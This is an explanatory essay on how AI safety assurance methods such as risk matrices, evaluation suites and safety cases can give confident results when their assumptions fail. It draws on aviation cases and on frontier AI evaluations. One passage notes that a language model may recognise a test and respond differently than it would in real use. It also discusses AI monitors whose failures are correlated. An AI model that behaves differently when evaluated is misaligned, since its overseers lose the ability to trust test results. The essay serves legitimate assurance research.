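# How AI safety assurance methods can give confident results when their assumptions fail

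## What assurance methods promise, and how they can fail unnoticed

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that deals with how a system's makers can justifiably convince themselves and others that it is acceptably safe. Engineers developed it for things whose failures kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and medical devices. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have adopted several of its methods and added some of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, with "rarely" given as a number such as once in a million demands. Assurance is the process of justifying such a claim, so that it is rational to believe it and highly likely that later experience will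 confirm it. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, hold that software system safety is mainly about what people know about a system and how much confidence that knowledge deserves.

An assurance method is a procedure meant to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Its artifact is the document or score it produces. Five methods matter most for AI at present. A risk matrix is a grid on which assessors place each hazard by its likelihood and severity, and the cell determines the hazard's rank. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on a model to produce scores. A model card (or system card, where it covers a whole product) is a published description of what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated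 use in a stated setting. A compliance checklist lists the documents and actions that a law, a standard or a company policy requires, and an assessor ticks off each one.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, and the products and agents built on them. Agents are programs in which a model takes actions for itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the definition to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under either definition, the systems that count as frontier AI keep changing, which is a problem for any method that needs a track record. Specialists disagree about how far safety-engineering methods transfer to these systems, but developers already use them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

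Every method also rests on design assumptions, which must be true of the system or its setting for the result to be valid. For example, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, developers defined the critical functions of medical software tightly so that it would behave predictably when controlling an infusion pump or a pacemaker. A tester who tries a pump at twenty flow rates therefore learns something about the rates in between. If the software were not predictable, the tester could still run the same test and fill in the same form, but would learn much less.

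### How much a passed check is worth

The probative value of a result is how far it should change a person's belief about safety. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when the probabilities are put as odds:

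odds of "safe" after the result = odds of "safe" before the result × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds that a system is safe. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, so the odds of "safe" start at 9 to 1, and a check passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. It raises the odds of "safe" to 42.75 to 1 and lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 2.3%.

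Now suppose that one of the check's design assumptions fails, and that 90% of dangerous systems pass. The ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.90, about 1.06. The same pass now leaves the chance of danger at about 9.5%, almost where it began. For a thousand systems the figures are these:

| | Assumption holds | Assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Dangerous systems that pass, out of 100 | 20 | 90 |
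| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.75 | 1.06 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 64% | 18% |

The report on any one system that passes is the same in both columns. Across all thousand reports, the overall pass rate rises from 87.5% to 94.5%, which a reader might well take for good news. As the last row of the table shows, a failed assumption makes a "fail" less reliable as well as a "pass", so a developer who gets a "fail" has less reason to act on it.

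Readers of an artifact seldom know whether its assumption holds. If they give a one in ten chance that it has failed, they should estimate that dangerous systems pass 27% of the time (nine tenths of 20% plus one tenth of 90%), which puts the chance of danger after a pass at about 3.1%. This correction is modest, but it is larger for checks that appear stronger. If only one dangerous system in ten thousand passes a check while its assumption holds, the check's likelihood ratio is 9,500. If there is a 1% chance that the assumption has failed, in which case 90% of dangerous systems pass, the ratio falls to about 104. Nearly all the remaining doubt then comes from the assumption, and more testing of the same kind does not reduce it.

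Bloomfield and Rushby sorted the doubts that remain in an assurance argument into three categories, all concerned with the argument itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes adding "contextual doubt", which arises from things outside the developer's control and from the developer's assumptions about the operating environment. The proposal is a conjecture, and the paper describes its analysis as preliminary.

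The 95% and the 20% in the example are invented, and hardly anybody has the corresponding numbers for real methods. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) complain in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that industries adopt safety methods before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then elaborate the methods instead of testing them. They write that twenty years of academic discussion of safety cases, which regulators in most safety-critical industries rely on, produced "a wealth of elaboration, and a near-total absence of evaluation". They say the same of risk assessment. The manifesto is openly a statement of opinion, but it cites a 2016 cross-industry review of safety cases, co-written by some of the original researchers, that also called for research on effectiveness. An unevaluated method may still be useful, but its users are guessing at its likelihood ratio, and most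 of them have a professional interest in guessing high.

### Probative blindness and silent failure

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) is the fullest treatment of this problem in safety science. Rae and Alexander define probative blindness as the phenomenon in which safety activities provide unwarranted assurance of safety. They find it both in hindsight analysis of accidents and in daily safety work, where it is more troubling because no accident has exposed the error. They distinguish it from similar phenomena and use historical cases to identify its characteristics and causes. Their description is meant to help people find out which of their current safety activities have probative value. In the terms of the example above, a probatively blind activity gives a reassuring result with a likelihood ratio near 1, but people's confidence rises as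 though the ratio were much higher.

The phrase "probative blindness" was in use before the 2017 paper. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* (Bishop, 2014), a post to a system safety mailing list, mentioned a keynote lecture on the subject by the safety engineer John McDermid. Bishop described the idea as people ignoring contrary evidence or not looking for it, and thought it could well apply to the Boeing 787. Another contributor to the thread, Matthew Squair, wrote that the aircraft's team and the US aviation regulator had misunderstood the value and limitations of testing in that case. These are mailing-list remarks, not the findings of an investigation. Bishop's description places the fault in people's attitude to evidence, whereas Rae and Alexander's 2017 definition concerns the activity. The difference matters for AI because a team can be curious, honest and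 keen to hear bad news, and still spend a month on an activity that would have given the same result for a dangerous system.

Other writers on safety have offered several explanations for why these failures go unnoticed. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who reviewed potential biases in safety management, point out that any theory or model of safety directs attention to some issues and away from others, so its users do not see what they are missing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists three weaknesses of current practice: confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact, and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia (CAIB) concluded that NASA missed the signal in the foam that came off the shuttle's fuel tank because organisational blind spots had left the shuttle programme with a myopic view of risk.

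*When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) examines a more recent case from defence procurement, the UK's Ajax armoured vehicle programme. It argues that institutions usually govern such programmes with structures designed for complicated problems, while the systems themselves are often complex, meaning that the behaviour that matters for safety arises from interactions among the parts and can't be predicted from the parts alone. The study traces four "epistemic pathologies" to this mismatch, including "decontextualised assurance" and the suppression of feedback. Of all these explanations, it comes closest to the problem with frontier AI because it starts from a mismatch between the method and the kind of system being assessed, rather than from negligence.

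A silent failure occurs when a method loses evidential value but its artifact still looks normal. It is one route to probative blindness, and it differs from the more familiar problems of fraud, ordinary error and visible breakdown. In fraud, a developer knowingly misreports the procedure, for example by inventing test results or dropping the bad ones, and an auditor with the raw records can find that out. Ordinary error, such as a slip in a spreadsheet or a test run on the wrong version of a model, also leaves a gap between the procedure and what people did, so a careful repeat will usually give a different answer. A visible breakdown is the least dangerous, because people stop relying on the method until someone fixes it. This happens when the test software crashes, or when every model gets full marks and the scores no longer separate them.

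In a silent failure, everyone follows the method correctly and reports the result honestly, but one of the method's assumptions is false. A second team that follows the same procedure will get the same misleading result, and the agreement will look like confirmation. To find the fault, somebody has to examine the assumption directly or test the method on a system whose faults are already known. A developer who learns that an assumption is false and keeps publishing the score has moved some way towards deception.

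But documenting a safety case also helps to expose implicit assumptions and makes the argument easier to challenge, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity that *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes with approval. This is true when the people writing the document look for problems. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion, and it can be hard to tell from the document alone which of the two produced it.

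### The assumptions that recur

Traditional safety engineering shows where assumptions enter. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the process for a system such as an aircraft's autopilot into eight steps. Engineers (1) describe the environment, (2) state what the system should do in it, (3) analyse the hazards, (4) write safety requirements, and (5) validate those requirements by establishing that they eliminate or mitigate all the hazards. They then (6) specify how the system will work, (7) verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements, and (8) combine everything into an assurance case.

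Bloomfield and Rushby say that no failure at step 7 has caused an accident in a modern aircraft, even though the industry verifies its software by fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and testing. They trace the failures behind accidents to step 5, and often through it to earlier steps. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes that involved MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Verification can succeed in such a case because it compares the system with requirements that omit the fatal hazard.

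AI makes most of the eight steps harder. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult because a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, and its developers do not know in detail how it works in any given instance. Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications, because the models' developers do not know what those applications will be.

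Some standards state their assumptions outright. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has rules for the software tools that engineers use in development. As *Quality assuring the quality assurance tool* summarises them, a company may accept a tool on the strength of "increased confidence from use", but only if the tool's specification has not changed, there are enough data from accumulated use, and somebody has recorded malfunctions systematically. Few AI assurance documents set out their own conditions so plainly. Six assumptions recur across the five methods, and frontier AI strains each of them:

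- *A fixed specification.* Engineers can verify a system only against a statement of what it ought to do. For general agents built on language models, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe, correctness is hard to specify and hard to check, and harm may come from a capability that works exactly as it should, as when a malicious user gets help with a biological weapon.
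- *A stable system and setting.* A result for one version in one setting carries over to later use only if neither changes much. Developers of frontier AI update models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools after the assessment.
- *Past failure data.* To estimate how often something goes wrong, assessors need a record of its going wrong. New models replace old ones within months, and the gravest harms that people fear from them have no such record.
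- *Representative tests.* Random tests can justify a reliability claim, such as a probability of failure on demand, if they follow the "operational profile", the mix of demands that the system will meet in use; *Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds one of its examples on this idea. People use frontier models for almost any task that can be done at a computer, and attackers pick their inputs on purpose, so nobody has a settled profile to sample from.
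- *A tested object that does not react to the test.* A steel beam bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is present. A language model takes the test in as text, and it may recognise a test and respond differently from the way it would respond to a customer.
- *Independent failures.* Two safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand only if their misses are unrelated. Checking the output of an AI system often takes another AI system, and models built in similar ways can share the same weak points.

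No method needs all six. A risk matrix depends most on failure data, and a model card depends most on the stability of the model it describes.

Testing would be insufficient even if its assumptions held. If a system fails on a proportion p of demands, the chance that it passes n random tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to be as low as 5%, n must be about 3/p. By that standard, a claim of less than one failure in a million demands requires about three million representative tests without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give less than one failure in a billion demands as the typical level for critical computer-controlled systems, which would require three billion tests. Aircraft engineers compensate for having fewer tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which developers of large neural networks lack.

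### Three ways for AI assurance to go wrong

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote for a November 2024 conference on frontier AI safety frameworks, opens by listing three ways AI assurance may fail. Assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims effectively to the public and other stakeholders.

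They criticized the choice of risks in the commitments that AI companies made in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit. In their reading, the commitments concentrated on existential threats from malicious users of future systems and passed over harms that need no malice: unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, work done worse because the systems are not very good, and a flood of mediocre information that erodes trust in institutions. A year later they called the existential threats remote because, they argued, current technology was a long way from real intelligence. Progress since then has made that forecast harder to defend. Their general warning does not depend on the forecast, because a sound result about one hazard is almost no evidence about a hazard that the assessors never considered (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

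They criticise the company and government frameworks they examined for relying on weak assurance techniques, such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and for then dealing with the faults by adjusting the model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They put more trust in external guards, which are simpler components that check the AI's behaviour while it runs and that engineers can assure by conventional means. Guards work best where someone can write down what acceptable behaviour is. They admit that a guard on a self-driving car may itself need AI to see the road. For a general-purpose agent, it is hard even to say what the guard should check.

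They write less about communication, but their remarks on vocabulary show why it is difficult. AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for many kinds of harm, while engineers of critical systems use it for harm that a system may do to its environment and "security" for harm that the environment may do to the system. The meanings of "hazard", "risk", "confidence" and "model" also vary between communities. A regulator who reads that a system "passed its safety evaluation" may think the claim covers much more than the testers intended. Even if everyone agreed on the terms, someone reading the result of the check in the worked example would need to know that 20% of dangerous systems pass it, and which assumptions that figure depends on.

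## Risk matrices: ranking hazards without frequency data

Of the five methods, developers usually use the risk matrix first because it does not require a finished system, only a list of possible hazards and people to rate them. The World Health Organization uses matrices for disease outbreaks and drinking water, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu note in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix as one way to express a model's systemic risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

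### From a hazard to a colour

Assessors design the grid before they name any hazard. They choose how many bands each axis has, where each band ends, and which colour each cell carries. They then name a hazard, rate it on both axes and read off the colour. In the oil industry, green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that somebody must act. These meanings come from JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum journal's summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

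Most risk matrices are based on the formula risk = likelihood × severity, which gives the expected loss. Their colours should rank hazards in roughly the same order as the formula, without requiring exact numbers.

Many organisations also number the bands and multiply the numbers, so that a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 5 make a score of 20. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this product has no defined meaning. The bands form an ordinal scale, which records only the order of its items. A hazard in likelihood band 4 is more likely than one in band 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, on which 4 is twice as much as 2.

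Suppose hazard A is rated 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and hazard B is rated 1 and 3. Multiplying the ratings gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3, so A ranks first. If the three severity bands are renumbered 1, 2 and 5, A still scores 4 but B scores 5 and now ranks first, even though the order of the bands and the information about both hazards are unchanged.

The ranks are less arbitrary when every band covers a factor of ten. Each rank then works like a logarithm, and since risk is likelihood times severity, adding the two ranks gives the very rough order of magnitude of the risk, which multiplying them does not. Two hazards in the same cell can still differ in risk by a factor of nearly a hundred.

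### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, which he calls range compression, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

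A two-by-two matrix shows why. Let likelihood *p* and severity *c* each run from 0 to 1, with a cut between "low" and "high" at 0.5. Hazards that are low on both axes are rated low, those that are high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium. Every hazard in the high cell has a risk (*p* × *c*) of at least 0.25 and every hazard in the low cell has less, so the matrix always ranks these two groups correctly. But the medium cells hold risks from 0 to almost 0.5, which overlap with both. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, only one pair in eight has one hazard rated high and the other rated low. In the other seven, the ratings are tied or may be in the wrong order.

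For his worse-than-random case, Cox put the hazards on a line, *p* = *z* − *c*, so that likelihood falls by exactly as much as severity rises. With *z* at 0.75, five hazards on the line come out as follows:

| Likelihood *p* | Severity *c* | Risk *p* × *c* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |
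| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the largest risk, and the same reversal occurs whenever two hazards on this line get different ratings. Every hazard in the low cell has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, and so a risk between 0.125 and 0.141. Every hazard in the medium cells has a risk below 0.125. If the hazards lie evenly along the line, four pairs in nine get different ratings and the rest tie. A manager who followed the ratings and tossed a coin for ties would pick the larger risk 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

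The line is a deliberately difficult case, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many of the settings where people use risk matrices. Safety work itself produces this correlation, because organisations put most effort into making the most severe hazards rarer.

Another of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, uses a matrix from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard. In the matrix's top frequency band, "frequent", hazards of negligible severity get a medium rating and all more severe hazards get a high rating.

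A risk matrix can give a lower rating to the system that leaks more fuel. One fuel system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first system is rated medium. A ten-pound spill is marginal or even critical, so the second is rated high. But over a week the first system loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The ratings don't reflect this because the assessor judged the severity of a single spill, as the form requires, and the top frequency band has no upper limit, so it includes both leak rates.

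Better colouring removes only some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through the proof, gives three conditions that Cox thought a sensible matrix should meet. Every red hazard should have a larger risk than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity should not move a hazard straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. On a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern meets all three conditions. The cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, the cells in the lowest band of either axis are green, and the rest are yellow.

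Even that pattern ranks some hazards in the wrong order. If the bands are equally wide, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1.0 is green with a risk of 0.30, while a hazard at 0.35 on both axes is yellow with a risk of 0.12. Cox's conditions force the grid to show catastrophes in the lowest likelihood band as green, or acceptable. A designer who wants to flag them has to break one of the conditions.

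### Tests on real material

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how oil companies and their engineers draw risk matrices. They searched a database of petroleum papers for those since 2000 that both recommended a risk matrix and showed one, then dropped repeated examples, which left 30. According to JPT, most of these papers had inconsistent colours, with some red cells "less risky" than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 gave the lowest number to the worst band and the others gave it the highest, and this choice alone can change which hazard ranks first. The reviewers also found that small changes in the width of the bands could produce large changes in the ranking. They noted that a top band of "over $20 million" groups a loss just above that amount with one of $50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP.

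The three found no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. But their review covers matrices drawn in papers, so it does not show how often a badly drawn matrix led to a bad decision.

Matrices did better in a test on health data. Vatanpour and colleagues rated twelve infection hazards of blood transfusion on scales adapted from Britain's National Health Service, using Canadian frequency figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held, but the matrix still put the observed infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the low ratings covered risks from 0.003 to 3. That wide spread within the low ratings shows that range compression did occur.

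The researchers had to invent hazards to get a reversal. They fitted a curve to the data and placed four imaginary infections in a gap where no real ones lay, at the edges of what the curve allowed. Two of these got a medium rating with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus had a low rating and a risk of 10 on the same curve. The researchers had also assigned the severities by judgement, each as a power of ten, so the test shows that the matrix agreed with the formula, but not whether either was right about the infections. They would still use matrices to start a discussion about priorities, but would not use the colours to make the decision.

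A matrix also has to make sense to the people who read it. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu on studies at Cambridge's Winton Centre, reports that members of the public got 7 of 18 risk comparisons right on a standard matrix and 11 right on a redesigned one. The redesigned matrix has scales that follow the exponential growth of risk and cells that get larger as the risk increases. The British government used that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. People also preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and this bias was strongest among highly numerate people. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is to inform.

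### The Boeing 737 MAX: a severity rating that depended on pilots

All these tests started with a likelihood and a severity that somebody had already supplied, and those inputs can be the weakest part. Krisper gives an example from ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, which offers "a few times a year" and "once a month or more" as neighbouring bands for how often a driver meets a situation. An assessor has to decide which band six times a year belongs in. In a borderline case, choosing the lower band can halve the product's development work, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

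Aviation uses a method similar to the matrix, in which the more severe a malfunction is, the rarer it has to be. A "major" malfunction is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. For the 737 MAX, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the automatic nose-down function described earlier, as "major" in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull against it, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorized procedure.

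Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed the assessment and found that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail's stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. On the accident flights, that fault also set off several alerts, including a stall warning that shook the control column, and the crews did not react as Boeing had expected. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots.

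Indonesian investigators of the first crash found that the assumptions about the crew were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The rating was a silent failure in that Boeing had used an accepted method, and another company could have reached the same answer. But there was some warning, because a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had responded to the malfunction in a simulator in 2012 and found the outcome catastrophic. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, while federal guidance assumed a response within four. Boeing kept the "major" rating, and with it a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

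### Rating the hazards of frontier AI

Boeing had decades of records on pilots and sensors, but Ziosi and colleagues say that no relevant historical data exist for some of the gravest AI hazards, such as humans losing control of a system. Assessors must then choose a likelihood band by opinion. If nothing they know would differ between a safe model and a dangerous one, they will put both in the same cell, and the rating will have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The finished matrix will look just like one based on twenty years of fault reports for an infusion pump.

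The hazards that developers worry about most are thought to be rare and extremely severe, while everyday errors are common and mostly mild. Matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated in this way. If the colours follow Cox's conditions, a biological attack carried out with a model's help can end up green because it falls in the lowest likelihood band, which may include both a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

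A hazard's rating also depends on how finely the assessor describes it, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) point out in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. Suppose a company puts the chance of such an attack in the next year at 4%. On a scale with bands a factor of ten wide, this might rate 3 for likelihood and, with a severity of 5, score 15. A more thorough colleague divides the hazard into eight routes to an attack, each with a chance of 0.5%. Each route falls one band lower and scores 10. If red starts at 12, the company now has eight yellow hazards instead of one red one, although the total danger has not changed. A matrix has no rule for adding the eight together. Koessler and Schuett advise keeping the level of detail consistent, which is hard when some hazards are much better understood than others.

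Different assessors can put the same hazard in different cells of the matrix, even with agreed descriptions. Colouring the cells also requires an agreed limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve company frameworks, and all of them got less than 25% for defining such a limit.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, has published a scheme that goes further than a colour and gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the formula:

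risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Term | Scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

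The first bracket measures severity in this scheme, but it doesn't count the number of people harmed. A permanent, instantaneous harm gets the full 4 points whether it affects one person or a million. The closest term to a measure of scale is "localised", which is a level of predictability.

The frequency term can change a score by at most a factor of four, although real frequencies can differ by a factor of millions. This is the opposite of the problem with Cox's wide bands. A very unlikely hazard with the worst mark on every other scale scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A frequent fault with the middle mark on the other four scales also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2). Because the formula adds and multiplies ranks, nobody can tell whether these equal scores reflect equal risk.

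The formula also lowers the score for controls that do not reduce the harm directly. In the document's template, a disinformation hazard starts at 49 and falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and puts an invisible watermark in the output. A watermark may help people spot fake text sooner, but making a hazard easy to detect can by itself cut a score from 64 to 40, even if just as many people read and believe the text. The formula also cannot produce the template's 49, because its two highest possible scores are 64 and 48.

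NVIDIA's document says that the company was not developing frontier models when it published the scheme. It treats the scores as inexact and considers relative levels across models and types of risk far more useful than the size of any one score. A preliminary step also places frontier models in the highest of five categories, where an independent committee must approve a detailed assessment regardless of the scores for individual hazards. This makes a low score less dangerous for a frontier model, but comparisons between hazards remain unreliable because arithmetic on ordinal scores does not guarantee a correct ranking.

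### The case for numbers, and what remains unsolved

Koessler and Schuett knew most of the objections and still "strongly recommend" matrices to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Matrices are easy to use, let managers compare AI hazards with financial and legal ones, and help explain priorities to leaders and auditors. To improve the matrices, they suggest adding a "global" band above "catastrophic", giving severity more weight than likelihood, and rating the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself.

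Where likelihood is too uncertain, one proposal is to replace it with vulnerability, which depends largely on whether controls exist and how well they work. Assessors can inspect existing controls even if the hazard has never occurred and so has no observed frequency. But judging how well a control will work against future attackers is partly a forecast, so some of the uncertainty remains.

Critics of matrices would replace the ranks with quantities. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence in the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power, divides an accident into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each event and combines the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a procedure and a workbook for applying this method to AI. Assessors systematically review a model's capabilities, its knowledge,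 what its setting lets it do and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the model to a harm and backwards from the harm to the model. For each pathway, they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results in a report card.

Because failure records are missing, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. These bands can look like the axis of a risk matrix, but they stand for stated quantities, so it makes sense to add up the estimates for the eight routes to an attack. A reader can also see which assumption produced a figure and dispute it. The estimates inside the bands still come largely from judgement.

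Other approaches model particular attacks in more detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with how often attackers attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete each step and how much harm results. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would raise each figure, and a computer simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Another approach estimates whether a risk has crossed a set limit by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

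The 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues for such models and describes their problems. The hardest problem is validation, because the usual ways to check a model need a record of what happened, and catastrophic AI risks have none. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage. The baseline is also disappearing, because fewer attacks will take place without help from AI.

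Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. For example, if an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, assuming independence gives a one in 100,000 chance that all five succeed. If all five depend on the same capability, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is one in ten. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related and ten have 45.

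Adding detail does not necessarily help. The workshop's participants doubted that the available data could support very complex models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. Some developers fill gaps in the data by asking language models to act as experts, but the paper warns that this is circular when those models are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. Ziosi and colleagues call for more work on when to rely on expert judgement in this field, and caution that numerical scores can hide uncertainty. A simulated loss of, say, $43 million a year may look like a measurement, while a matrix is visibly crude.

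Jackson and colleagues want several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be enough to choose a safeguard. Approving a release is harder because any model covers only some of the ways harm could occur. Many current estimates are therefore in effect lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptably low.

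## Evaluation suites: what a passed test supports

A developer with a working model can use an evaluation suite to replace some of the opinions in a risk matrix with observations. Other people can often check these observations by repeating the tasks.

### From a safety property to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February of that year, gives a clear example of how a test leads to a decision. Anthropic's safety policy requires extra safeguards once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so Anthropic gave the model research tasks, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Every step from the property to the decision depends on an assumption:

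| Step | In this example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Models without this ability don't pose the danger |
| Tasks | Speeding up code, training small models | A model that could do the job would do well on these tasks |
| Score | The best speed-up in 30 trials | The scoring is correct, and the testers got the model's best work |
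| Threshold | A 300-fold speed-up, equated with 40 hours of expert work | Dangerous models would score above this line |
| Decision | A lower score helps to rule the ability out | The tested model and tools match those in later use |

A low score on a dangerous-capability test like this one is reassuring, but the score would also be low if the assumption about the tasks were false.

### What a run without failures shows

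Other tests count failures. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 requests for help with something dangerous and the model refuses them all. Rearranging the earlier formula for failure-free testing gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For 10,000 trials the bound is 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses of the same kind.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the 10,000 requests are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%. If the model is sensitive to wording, a refusal of one version is weak evidence about the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 25 rewordings of harmful requests, written by another model, and found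 that small changes that kept the meaning could alter the probability of a harmful answer. It concluded that an estimate for a single request does not indicate how a model behaves.

Engineers of safety-critical software met the limits of failure-free testing decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an assessor with no earlier opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is:

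t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the belief. In one example, an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million, must essentially believe before testing that the program will run a million hours without failing.

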